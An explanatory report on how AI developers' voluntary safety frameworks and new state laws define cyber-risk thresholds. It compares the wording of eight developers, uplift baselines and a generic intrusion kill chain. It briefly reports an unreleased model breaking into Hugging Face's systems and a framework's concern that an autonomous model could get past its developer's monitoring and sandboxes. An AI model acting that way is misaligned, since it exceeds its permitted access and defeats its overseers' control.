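# Cyber-risk thresholds in AI developers' voluntary safety frameworks

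## What a cyber threshold is and what it is for

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer lists the severe risks it tests its most capable models for and states what it will do when a model reaches a set level. Nearly all of these frameworks cover hacking. A cyber threshold is the level of hacking ability, or of risk from hacking, at which the developer has committed to add safeguards, restrict the release or stop. Setting the level in advance lets the developer make part of the decision before it has a finished model and a launch date, which would make it more tempting to read the evidence generously.

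### The if-then form

A developer names a severe risk, sets a threshold, tests models against it, and acts once a model reaches it. The Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, calls this an "if-then" structure in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). In the forum's account, the developer first checks whether the model could enable extreme harm if people could use it without further safeguards. If so, the developer must then judge whether the risk that remains after it adds safeguards is low enough to release the model or continue training it. A model that can break into well-defended networks may therefore reach a cyber threshold and still be released, if the developer thinks its filters, access checks and monitoring are good enough.

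The forum considers thresholds most useful for risks with four features: the model adds to the danger beyond what a search engine already offers, the possible harm is very large, there is a credible path to that harm, and it would happen quickly or be hard to undo. The forum describes harm of this size as severe harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars, far more than ransomware at a single shop would cause, but it concedes that developers share no standard figure.

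The first of these features is measured against a baseline, which is what an attacker could do without the model, using existing tools, hired people and earlier models. Uplift is the improvement the model gives over that baseline. A developer can freeze the baseline at some date, say 2023, or update it as the market changes. A frozen baseline keeps the standard steady but may handicap a cautious developer whose rivals release similar models with weaker safeguards. A moving baseline avoids that problem but allows what the forum calls "risk creep". If each of five successive models is only slightly more useful to attackers than the last, none of them looks like a big step, but the fifth may be far more dangerous than anything available before the first.

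Voluntary safety frameworks date from 2023, when METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed the concept. Anthropic published the first that September, and OpenAI published a beta version of its own later that year. In May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish such frameworks and to set thresholds beyond which they would consider a severe risk intolerable unless they had adequately mitigated it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) quotes a passage from the commitments that let the companies define these thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people would use the model.

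Four more companies signed later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve companies had published a policy by December 2025. Nine of the policies included capability thresholds, nine included conditions for halting a deployment, and eight included conditions for halting development. Every policy except that of the South Korean company Naver listed hacking or malware among the threats.

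### One intrusion, step by step

The thresholds use terms from computer security, and an invented but ordinary example illustrates most of them. Suppose a criminal group wants to extort money from an engineering firm with a few hundred employees.

The group starts with reconnaissance. It scans the firm's internet addresses, reads the staff pages, and finds a remote-access gateway running outdated software. The software has a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an outsider make it do something its makers did not intend. The vendor learned of the flaw two months ago and issued a patch, but the firm has not installed it. If nobody able to fix the flaw had known about it, it would be a zero-day, so called because defenders have had zero days to respond.

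Next the group needs an exploit, which is working code or a procedure that uses the flaw to gain access or control. Somebody may well have already published one for an old flaw. For a zero-day, the group would have to find the flaw and write the exploit itself, which takes much rarer skill.

The exploit gives the intruders access to the gateway, but only with the limited rights of the program they hijacked. They look for a second weakness, perhaps a badly configured service, and use it to become administrator of that machine, a step called privilege escalation. On the gateway they find a technician's stored password and use it to log in to a file server, then to the server that manages everyone's accounts. Moving between machines inside the network in this way is called lateral movement. Finally, they copy out the firm's drawings, encrypt the originals and send their demand.

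Security specialists call the whole sequence a kill chain. The firm could have broken it by installing the patch, asking the technician for a second proof of identity, or noticing a large file transfer at three in the morning. A hardened target is a system whose owners do such things to a good current standard. A model helps most at the step where an attacker would otherwise have got stuck, so the same model can matter a great deal to one attacker and hardly at all to another. For example, a group that already has a working exploit gains little from a second one. End-to-end automation means that a model carries out the whole chain with no person guiding the steps.

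Three tools recur in discussions of how to test for cyber risk. MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques that gives analysts a common vocabulary for the steps of an attack. A capture-the-flag (CTF) task is a self-contained hacking exercise. The tester can automatically check the answer, which is often a hidden string of text called the flag. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model can safely attempt a multi-step attack, though often with no defenders trying to remove it.

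### Four kinds of threshold

A developer can define a cyber threshold in terms of any of four quantities. The examples below are simplified, except the last, which follows Koessler and colleagues.

| Kind | What the developer looks at | Cyber example |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Computing operations used in training | Any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train must go through hacking tests |
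| Capability threshold | What the model can do | The model can find and exploit a zero-day in hardened software without help |
| Outcome threshold | A harmful result in a described scenario | The model makes it possible to take over a fully patched corporate network automatically, from first scan to final theft |
| Risk threshold | Likelihood and size of harm | The chance that criminals use the model to do X dollars of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points |

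The Frontier Model Forum, in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), describes a trade-off between how easily a threshold can be measured and how closely it relates to harm. Training compute is the easiest of the four to measure, and a developer can forecast it before training starts. But two models with equal compute may differ widely in hacking skill, so the forum treats compute as a first filter, followed by a comparison with a reference model. Capabilities are a better proxy for danger, and developers can test for them, though imperfectly. An outcome threshold ties the model directly to a real-world harm, but it requires the developer to devise a scenario that is both comprehensive and realistic enough to test.

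A risk threshold addresses the thing that people actually care about. Written out, the example in the table is

P(damage ≥ X with the model) − P(damage ≥ X without the model) ≤ Y.

To fill in the left-hand side, a developer would need to know how many criminals would try, how often they would succeed with and without the model, and how quickly defenders would adapt. Other industries work with such numbers. Koessler and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. They also cite the British nuclear rule that a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above one in ten thousand is unacceptable. Engineers in those fields can often draw on records of component failure. Koessler and colleagues consider the estimates for AI still highly unreliable, and a hard limit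 might tempt a company to produce artificially low ones.

The paper recommends that companies use both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk it will accept, then use that figure to help set its capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when it makes decisions. The paper also says that regulators are the most legitimate actors to decide how much risk is acceptable.

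In practice, developers have mostly set capability thresholds directly. The forum tabulated six companies' cyber thresholds as of January 2026, and classed five companies as using capability thresholds and only Meta as using outcome thresholds. A company can test a model against a capability threshold, but the threshold leaves open how much harm a model just below it could do. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether the companies' capability thresholds kept risk to an acceptable level.

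### Why hacking is hard to bound

Developers also set thresholds for biological weapons, where knowledge that speeds up drug discovery can also help a weapon-maker. Legitimate and harmful uses overlap more closely in hacking. A firm that pays testers to break into its own network wants them to perform nearly every step in the case above. A request to find the flaws in a piece of code may read exactly the same whether it comes from its maintainer or a thief, and a developer that refuses both leaves the flaw in place for an attacker with another tool. The Frontier Model Forum therefore wants developers to weigh the benefit to defenders. It notes that many frameworks focus on capabilities that could tip the balance between attack and defence. That balance depends on the model, but also on who gets access first and how fast organisations install patches.

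The second difficulty is that the standard changes over time. A known pathogen keeps roughly the same properties from year to year, but software vendors close old flaws and ship new ones, and a technique that looked advanced may become routine defensive practice. A phrase such as "hardened target" therefore changes its meaning even when the framework's text stays the same. The forum admits that there is limited consensus even today on what counts as best practice in security.

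A model's hacking skill is easier to observe than its ability to help with a biological attack. A tester can have a model attack a simulated network and see whether it gets in, while no responsible tester would rehearse the release of a pathogen. There is also a long record of real cyberattacks to learn from, going back to the Morris worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988. It is harder to decide what level of hacking skill is too high.

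### What "voluntary" means in December 2026

The frameworks began as promises that nobody could enforce, but a California law now makes them partly enforceable against the largest developers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, on September 29, 2025, effective January 1, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). AGORA, a database of AI laws, has the full text under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The act applies to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and it requires developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. If a developer breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

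Under SB 53, developers still set their own thresholds, though they must describe how they define and assess them. They can also change a threshold, but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), defends this division of labour, arguing that the companies hold much of the relevant expertise and government bodies can check their claims. The weakness is that a developer that sets its cyber threshold very high, or words it loosely, can comply fully with the law yet seldom have to act.

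SB 53 also defines cyber risk more narrowly than many frameworks do. Its "catastrophic risk" means a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. For biological and other such weapons, expert-level assistance from a model is enough, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". An intrusion in which a person steers the model therefore seems to fall outside the cyber clause, however much the model helped. A developer could argue that its commitments on models that help human hackers are not part of the framework the statute enforces. The attorney general could respond that the statute requires the developer to comply with "its own frontier AI framework".

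New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, and the act will take effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The Assembly's text of the amendment, on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* page, follows California's law almost word for word, but it requires the developer to describe its thresholds "in detail" and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million after a first violation. Illinois has also enacted a law on safety frameworks, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

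The European Union's AI Act treats general-purpose models that took more than 10^25 operations to train as posing systemic risk and places stricter duties on their providers. A voluntary code of practice fills in the detail. Under the measure that METR quotes, signatories must define measurable tiers of risk in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached, but they choose where to set the thresholds. Neither the Californian nor the New York text requires thresholds to be measurable.

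American policy is divided on whether AI companies should continue to regulate themselves. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that the heads of leading AI companies met President Trump in Washington at the end of September 2026 and endorsed self-regulation by the industry. By then California had passed laws on who may audit AI systems, but these do not require developers to obtain an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. On November 18 the state went further, recommending that it, rather than the companies, set baseline safety standards, with independent testing throughout training and deployment. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presents these as proposals, and they are not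 law.

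## What the published thresholds say

By January 2026, eight developers had set a cyber threshold: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, the Abu Dhabi company G42 and the coding start-up Magic. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), written for the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, collects the wording of all eight. The Frontier Model Forum's table of six member companies adds two lower Microsoft levels that the paper omits. The thresholds share many words but measure different things. Some describe what a model can do alone, others describe the help it gives a person, and Google DeepMind's describes only the harm that would follow.

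### The wordings side by side

The table paraphrases each threshold as it stood in January 2026.

| Developer and document | Level | What the model does or makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | High | Removes the limits on scaling up attacks, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter in practice |
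| | Critical | With tools, finds zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems and writes working exploits without human help; or invents and carries out new attack strategies against hardened targets, given only a general goal |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 (2025) | None named | Greatly strengthens or automates sophisticated destructive attacks, for example through new zero-day exploit chains, complex malware or large, hard-to-detect intrusions |
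| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 (2025) | Cyber uplift level 1 | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (2025) | Cyber 1 | Automated takeover, from start to finish, of a company-sized network protected to best practice |
| | Cyber 2 | Automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can find and patch them |
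| | Cyber 3 | Widespread economic damage through long-running scams at scale |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework (2025) | Low | Helps to gather public information on security threats, but cannot usefully plan or carry out an attack |
| | Medium | Helps a low-skilled attacker with simple spoofing, phishing or social engineering by automating parts of the work, such as picking targets |
| | High | Meaningfully helps a low-to-medium-skilled attacker with highly disruptive or destructive attacks, for example through new zero-day exploit chains or complex malware |
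| | Critical | Meaningfully helps a low-skilled attacker to find and exploit major vulnerabilities, or enables a well-resourced expert to use new and effective strategies against hardened targets |
| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework (2025) | Critical | Enables a moderately skilled attacker to discover new, valuable vulnerabilities and to automate their exploitation, beyond what public tools allow |
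| G42, Frontier AI Safety Framework (2025) | None named | Automates powerful attacks on secured or unsecured targets in a way that could cause critical damage |
| Magic, AGI Readiness Policy, version 1.0 (2024) | Critical | Is effective in real attacks: makes zero-days or attacks on critical infrastructure far cheaper for an expert, reaches a major government's secrets, and gives a talented undergraduate a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure |
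| xAI, risk management framework (2025) | No cyber threshold | Refuses harmful requests under a basic policy |

Anthropic's row records the wording of its policy before version 3, which is now in force. The company also has a Frontier Compliance Framework, which sorts AI-enabled cyber offences into risk tiers. Those tiers take account of how novel and persistent an attack is and how much of it the model automates. Jackson and colleagues regard these as potentially important additions to the policy's criteria, but they found no explicit link between the tiers and any threshold.

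xAI told readers of its framework that it planned to publish more thresholds later. It does define the catastrophes it wants to prevent, as events that cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage through weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. But it had not said which hacking skills would make a model capable of causing one, so a tester would have nothing to compare a result with.

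Jackson and colleagues count Cohere, Naver and Nvidia as acknowledging cyber risk without setting a threshold for it. This may overstate Naver's position, since METR found that its policy does not list hacking as a threat. Six more companies had promised a framework but not yet published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, TII and Zhipu AI. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither published a framework nor promised to.

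### One model, eight answers

Suppose a model can take over a mid-sized company's network on its own, but only by using published exploits and stolen passwords, without finding any new vulnerabilities.

OpenAI would have good reason to rate this model High if the network counts as "reasonably hardened". Amazon would not have to act, because its threshold requires new vulnerabilities. Meta would not have to act either if the model fails against a fully patched network protected by multi-factor authentication. G42's threshold covers unsecured targets, so G42 would only have to decide whether the damage could be critical. Anthropic, under version 2.2, would have to decide whether an attack that relies on known techniques is "sophisticated". Microsoft would rate the model High if it lets a low-to-medium-skilled attacker do something highly disruptive. Magic's threshold begins with effectiveness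 in real attacks, which this model has, but the cases that follow involve zero-days, critical infrastructure or government secrets. Magic would have to decide whether the opening words are enough by themselves.

Google DeepMind could not determine whether a model had reached its cyber threshold without estimating the damage. The threshold names no skill, attacker or target. The Frontier Model Forum classes it as a capability threshold, but it refers to expected harm, which combines the likelihood and size of a harm, as a risk threshold does. Google's wording gives no figure for either and doesn't specify how much help counts as "sufficient uplift". This vagueness may keep the text from becoming outdated as attack techniques change, but it also means that an outsider with a full set of test results could not tell from the threshold alone whether a model had reached it.

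Meta works in the opposite direction, from an outcome threshold to a capability that testers can score. For each harmful outcome, it describes a threat scenario and lists the capabilities that would enable it. The Cyber 1 scenario is a complete attack on a well-defended company, for instance to demand a ransom or steal its most valuable designs. The enabling capability is reliable, professional-level success on complex capture-the-flag tasks, though these exercises may not resemble an intrusion into a real company. Meta is also the only one of the eight to include fraud. Its Cyber 3 scenario covers scams in which the criminal wins a victim's trust over weeks, evades platforms' controls and moves the money.

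The top two of Microsoft's four levels, High and Critical, overlap. A model that helps a low-skilled attacker discover new zero-day exploit chains fits one of Microsoft's examples for High, but it also seems to help them "identify and exploit major vulnerabilities", which is Critical. Microsoft could separate the levels by how much the model helps or how badly the targets are harmed, but it uses "meaningful uplift" for both levels. The distinction is clearer for experts, whom Microsoft mentions only at Critical.

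### How OpenAI's thresholds changed

OpenAI has revised its framework once and has announced a second rewrite. It published the first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, on December 18, 2023, with four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. Version 2, *Preparedness Framework*, is dated April 15, 2025 and has only High and Critical. OpenAI explained that the lower levels had played no operational part in its preparedness work. A commentary on the change, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, concedes that every decent model would by then be at least Medium, but defends the lower levels as a scale for thinking about how capable a model was. Microsoft still has such a scale, though only its upper levels describe severe attacks.

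Version 2 also dropped the beta version's measure of efficiency, which was whether a model more than doubled operators' productivity on key hacking tasks. Jackson and colleagues point out the removal but could give no reason for it. Of the other developers, only Magic and Meta include a cost or a length of time in their cyber thresholds.

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework explains more fully why each level matters. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm by raising the volume of familiar kinds of cyberattack. A Critical model creates a kind of threat "with no ready precedent". OpenAI's example is a lone attacker who can find and use exploits for all software and turn them on military or industrial systems.

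For a model at the High level, OpenAI requires security controls during development, safeguards against misuse before any outside release, and safeguards against harmful behaviour by the model before large-scale internal use. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security standards for that level.

OpenAI's framework is less clear about the baseline for measuring added risk. OpenAI only tracks risks that would be new compared with existing tools, and it gives the tools of 2021 as an example. Its High threshold for biological and chemical weapons also refers to 2021. Its High threshold for hacking refers to "existing bottlenecks", which could mean those of 2021 or those on the day of the test. Measuring from the day of the test could allow risk creep, where each new model adds too little risk to cross the threshold but the total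 keeps growing.

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman called the High cyber threshold vague and objected to the word "automating" because a model might greatly strengthen human hackers well before it automated their work. OpenAI wrote that the model removes bottlenecks "including by" automating attacks, which weakens the objection by suggesting that automation is only one way to qualify. A cautious reader at OpenAI could therefore count a large boost to human hackers as High, while a less cautious one could wait for automation. Stein-Perlman also thought that Critical sounded extremely high, but OpenAI placed a model at that level less than seventeen months after publishing the text.

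Version 2 also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards, though not its thresholds, if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm the release, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it publicly. Its safeguards would also have to remain stronger than the other company's. The clause addresses the worry that a cautious developer will lose out to less cautious rivals, but it means that a model at the same threshold could have weaker safeguards if a rival's are weak.

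#### Other descriptions of the same levels

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* (December 2025) describes High differently from the framework. It applies the label to models that can develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems, or that can "meaningfully assist" complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. The vulnerability criterion is stricter than the framework's, since a vulnerability can be "operationally relevant" without being a zero-day, but the intrusion criterion is looser because assistance is enough. The difference mattered in practice because OpenAI was already planning as though each new model could reach High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

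The new laws led OpenAI to write yet another version. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company sets out its framework for the purposes of California's SB 53, together with the public summary that it provides under the European code of practice. The document has three cyber tiers:

- Tier 1 covers help that is no better than public sources, and also material technical help with known attack methods.
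- Tier 2 follows High closely, but specifies substantial uplift to "small organizations". The Preparedness Framework names no attacker at this level.
- Tier 3 repeats Critical almost word for word.

OpenAI calls these thresholds measurable, though none of the tiers contains a number. The capabilities they describe are almost identical in the Preparedness Framework and the document for regulators, but the harm they are meant to warn of has changed. In the Preparedness Framework, severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In the document for regulators, it includes harm at about California's level, which is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The dollar figures differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

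OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. But California's attorney general would presumably start with the document OpenAI has named as its statutory framework, so promises that appear only in the Preparedness Framework would be harder to enforce.

#### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework again. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites an unreleased OpenAI model's break-in to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and early evidence that another model, Astra, might reach Critical. OpenAI said the revised framework would bring monitoring, alignment (making models behave as intended) and security together across training and deployment. Constantin's *OpenAI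 is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the old framework no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building.

OpenAI had anticipated part of the problem in Version 2. One danger it listed for a High model was that a model able to work alone for long periods could get past the company's own monitoring and sandboxes, which are closed environments meant to keep a model away from other systems. OpenAI had also written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

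OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on September 1. *Path to Astra* links to the company's 2025 announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, as the framework OpenAI applied. *Path to Astra* summarises Critical as finding and exploiting unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The framework itself requires zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in "critical systems", with no human intervention. The summary may have been shortened for general readers, but a model could meet it without meeting the full definition.

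OpenAI was still using the two levels in November. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reported that the company had rated its new security model Critical and the model's predecessor High. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* described Critical in terms that match version 2, including exploits of any severity.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, describes changes in the company's practice, such as training its most advanced models without live internet access and introducing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI appears not to have published a rewritten Preparedness Framework by early December, so for now it applies thresholds from April 2025 alongside safeguards it developed largely after July 2026.

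### Two counts of the common elements

Jackson and colleagues broke the thresholds into recurring elements and listed the developers that use each one. The Frontier Model Forum also described common elements, mostly without naming companies. It found a consensus on two core capabilities: significantly helping people with limited expertise conduct sophisticated attacks, and carrying out a whole attack autonomously. Both accounts match the wording of the quoted thresholds only loosely.

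They disagree most about whether the frameworks address highly skilled attackers. Jackson and colleagues list Meta, Microsoft and Google DeepMind as concerned with such attackers, while the forum writes that frameworks generally do not discuss how they might use a model. Microsoft's Critical level, which the forum reproduces in its table, refers to a "well-resourced and expert actor". Google's wording does not specify an attacker. Meta mentions experts only as a standard for the model, comparing its skill in exercises with a professional's and its speed in finding flaws with a human team's. Jackson and colleagues may have drawn on other parts of the Google and Meta documents. They also leave out Magic, which refers to both an expert attacker and a talented undergraduate. In the quoted wordings, two of the eight developers, Microsoft and Magic, refer to expert attackers.

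Only two of the forum's six member companies, Microsoft and Amazon, name a less skilled attacker in their thresholds, although the forum says its members share a concern about novices. Amazon's attacker already has an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive hacking. Anthropic and Google refer to enhancement or uplift without saying for whom. OpenAI's and Meta's thresholds do not mention helping a person.

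The forum's claim that nearly every company treats zero-day discovery as a major marker is better supported. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Magic all use the term, and Amazon's "new, high-value vulnerabilities" means much the same thing. Jackson and colleagues leave Amazon off their zero-day list and place it under new attack strategies, together with Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Only OpenAI and Microsoft refer to new strategies, both at the Critical level. A new vulnerability is not a new strategy, because an attacker may exploit it in an entirely routine attack.

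Automation is harder to count because the thresholds refer to automating different amounts of the attack. OpenAI and Meta describe a model that completes the whole chain, and Jackson and colleagues list only those two. The forum's claim that "most frameworks" cover fully or mostly automated attacks is true of its members only if their thresholds are read generously. Anthropic's wording would apply to a model that either automates attacks or merely enhances them. Amazon's covers the automatic development and exploitation of vulnerabilities, but not the later movement through a network. G42, which is outside the forum, refers to automating powerful operations without saying whether a person may still guide some of the steps. Jackson and colleagues quote G42's threshold but do not list the company under any element.

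A separate entry for multi-stage operations lists OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Anthropic belongs there too, since its wording includes "extensive hard-to-detect network intrusions", which would be difficult to carry out in one step. The case for including Microsoft is weaker, because its framework refers to chains of exploits and to executing strategies but does not describe an intrusion from entry to theft.

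Jackson and colleagues list four developers under attacks on infrastructure: OpenAI, Microsoft, Magic and xAI. Microsoft and Magic explicitly mention critical infrastructure, and OpenAI uses the similar term "critical systems". xAI mentions infrastructure only in its definition of a catastrophe and has no cyber threshold.

Jackson and colleagues' list does not include hardened targets, but whether a threshold requires them matters a good deal to how demanding it is. As the forum notes, several companies do require them. OpenAI requires them at both levels, Meta in its outcomes for intrusion and zero-days, and Microsoft in the part of its Critical level that concerns experts, while G42 explicitly does not require them.

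The grid applies the same criteria to all eight developers. "Yes" means the quoted threshold names the element, counting Meta's scenarios as part of its threshold. "Partly" means the threshold implies the element or covers a narrower version. Six developers' thresholds cover the discovery of unknown vulnerabilities, more than cover any other element. Google's row is empty because its threshold describes only harm, but Google may still consider these elements when it tests a model.

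| Developer | Less skilled attacker | Expert attacker | Unknown vulnerabilities | Multi-stage intrusion | End-to-end automation | Hardened target | Critical infrastructure | New strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | – | – | Yes | Yes | Partly | – | – | – |
| Google DeepMind | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
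| Meta | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | – | Yes | – | Partly | – | – | – |
| G42 | – | – | – | Partly | Partly | – | – | – |
| Magic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | – | – | Yes | – |

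## Help to less skilled attackers

Only three of the eight developers, Microsoft, Amazon and Magic, mention less skilled attackers in their thresholds. Microsoft refers to low-skilled and low-to-medium-skilled attackers without describing them further. Amazon's attacker understands offensive hacking about as well as an undergraduate who has studied it. Magic describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million worth of computing.

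The Frontier Model Forum describes the relevant help as specialised knowledge, troubleshooting or step-by-step instruction that meaningfully reduces the expertise, resources or time a low-skilled attacker needs. In the engineering-firm case, a novice might download a published exploit for the remote-access gateway and fail to make it work. A model could explain the error message, correct the settings and suggest what to try once the novice is inside. It could also run the exploit itself, and then the novice would not need to understand the explanation.

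### Why wider access can raise total harm

A model can increase total harm without making any single attack worse. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a set of cyber risk models that divide AI's effect into four parts: the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success at each step, and the harm an attack does. With a single probability for the whole attack, this becomes

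expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × harm per success.

Suppose 1,000 criminals each try ten break-ins a year, succeed 2% of the time and do $50,000 of damage with each success. Together they carry out 200 successful attacks a year and do $10 million of damage. If a new model draws in another 4,000 people and raises everyone's success rate to 6%, there are 3,000 successful attacks and $150 million of damage, although each victim still loses $50,000. The larger number of attackers multiplies the harm by five, and the higher success rate multiplies it by three.

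This calculation probably overstates the effect, because newcomers would compete for the same badly defended targets and defenders would react. But attackers with little skill are a real concern. Jackson and colleagues describe one who used an AI coding agent in 2025 to extort 17 organisations in a month.

It is unclear whether the thresholds cover harm that builds up from many small attacks. The Frontier Model Forum leaves open how to weigh help that creates a large population of novice attackers against help that lets one attacker carry out an enormous attack. Microsoft's High level requires the attacks themselves to be highly disruptive or destructive, which a $50,000 theft is not. California's definition of catastrophic risk counts only the damage from a single incident, so 3,000 small incidents would not meet it.

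### Two ways to measure uplift

Uplift can be defined as a difference in the probability of success:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success with the baseline).

It can also be defined as a ratio of time or cost:

speed-up = time needed with the baseline ÷ time needed with the model.

Suppose a novice who tries to break into a small company's network succeeds 2% of the time with a search engine, 6% with an existing open model (one that anyone can download and run) and 8% with a developer's new model. The new model's uplift is 6 percentage points over the search engine and 2 points over the open model, or 60 and 20 extra break-ins per 1,000 attempts.

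Ratios depend on the baseline too. If the novice needs 40 hours with the search engine, 20 with the open model and 16 with the new one, the new model's speed-up is 2.5 relative to the search engine and 1.25 relative to the open model.

The two measures can also give different results. A professional who nearly always succeeds without the model can hardly become more likely to succeed, but may finish in a quarter of the time with it. For a novice who never succeeds without the model, a speed-up cannot be calculated, because there is no unaided finishing time to compare against.

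### The baseline problem

The developer in the example might decide that an uplift of more than 3 points is too much. Its new model would exceed that limit if the baseline is a search engine, but not if the baseline is the open model. The next model might raise the novice's success rate to 10%, and the three after that to 12%, 14% and 16%. If each model becomes part of the baseline for its successor, none adds more than 2 points and the developer never has to act, even though the novice ends up succeeding eight times as often as with a search engine.

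Alaga and Chen (2025) object to this kind of risk creep in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. They distinguish a pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a post-AI baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available. They found that developers did not consistently specify which baseline they used. They recommend that developers state their baseline and prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high.

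Developers have good reasons to measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. If a criminal can already download a model that succeeds 6% of the time, withholding a new one that succeeds 8% of the time prevents at most the other 2 points, and it also keeps the model from defenders. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) call the approach sensible in general. They note that absolute risk is hard to quantify because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context, while a comparison can be informative even when nobody knows the absolute probabilities. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a frozen baseline ignores changes in the threat that have nothing to do with AI.

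The table applies the example to the baselines that developers' frameworks described in 2025. The OpenAI row is based on its Preparedness Framework, and the other rows are based on the Frontier Model Forum and Williams and colleagues. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

| Developer | What it compared a model with | Uplift in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | The world as it was in 2023 | 6 points, if nothing in 2023 was better than a search engine |
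| OpenAI | Existing tools, with those of 2021 as an example | 6 points by the standard of 2021, 2 by today's |
| Microsoft | Tools and information available now, including open models | 2 points |
| Meta | Everything already available, including other developers' most advanced models | 2 points |
| Amazon | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | 6 or 2 points, depending on whether "existing tools" include AI models |

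Meta's test could be harder to meet than the table suggests. Its framework defines a model as critical only if the threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". So if another company's model also made the attack possible, even if less often, Meta's model might stay below the threshold. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies this test in practice.

A developer can use a baseline to decide whether a model has reached a threshold and how strong its safeguards must then be. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework used the fixed 2023 baseline for the first decision, but allowed weaker safeguards if a rival passed the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic argued that its own model would then add little risk. OpenAI's framework has a similar clause, with the conditions described in the previous section.

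Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can verify this argument, because they would have to judge both the rival's model and its safeguards from outside. For misuse, the argument also holds only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. The last condition seems especially doubtful in hacking, because an attacker could ask the stronger model for pieces of code that look harmless and use the less guarded one to assemble the attack. Williams and colleagues also find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

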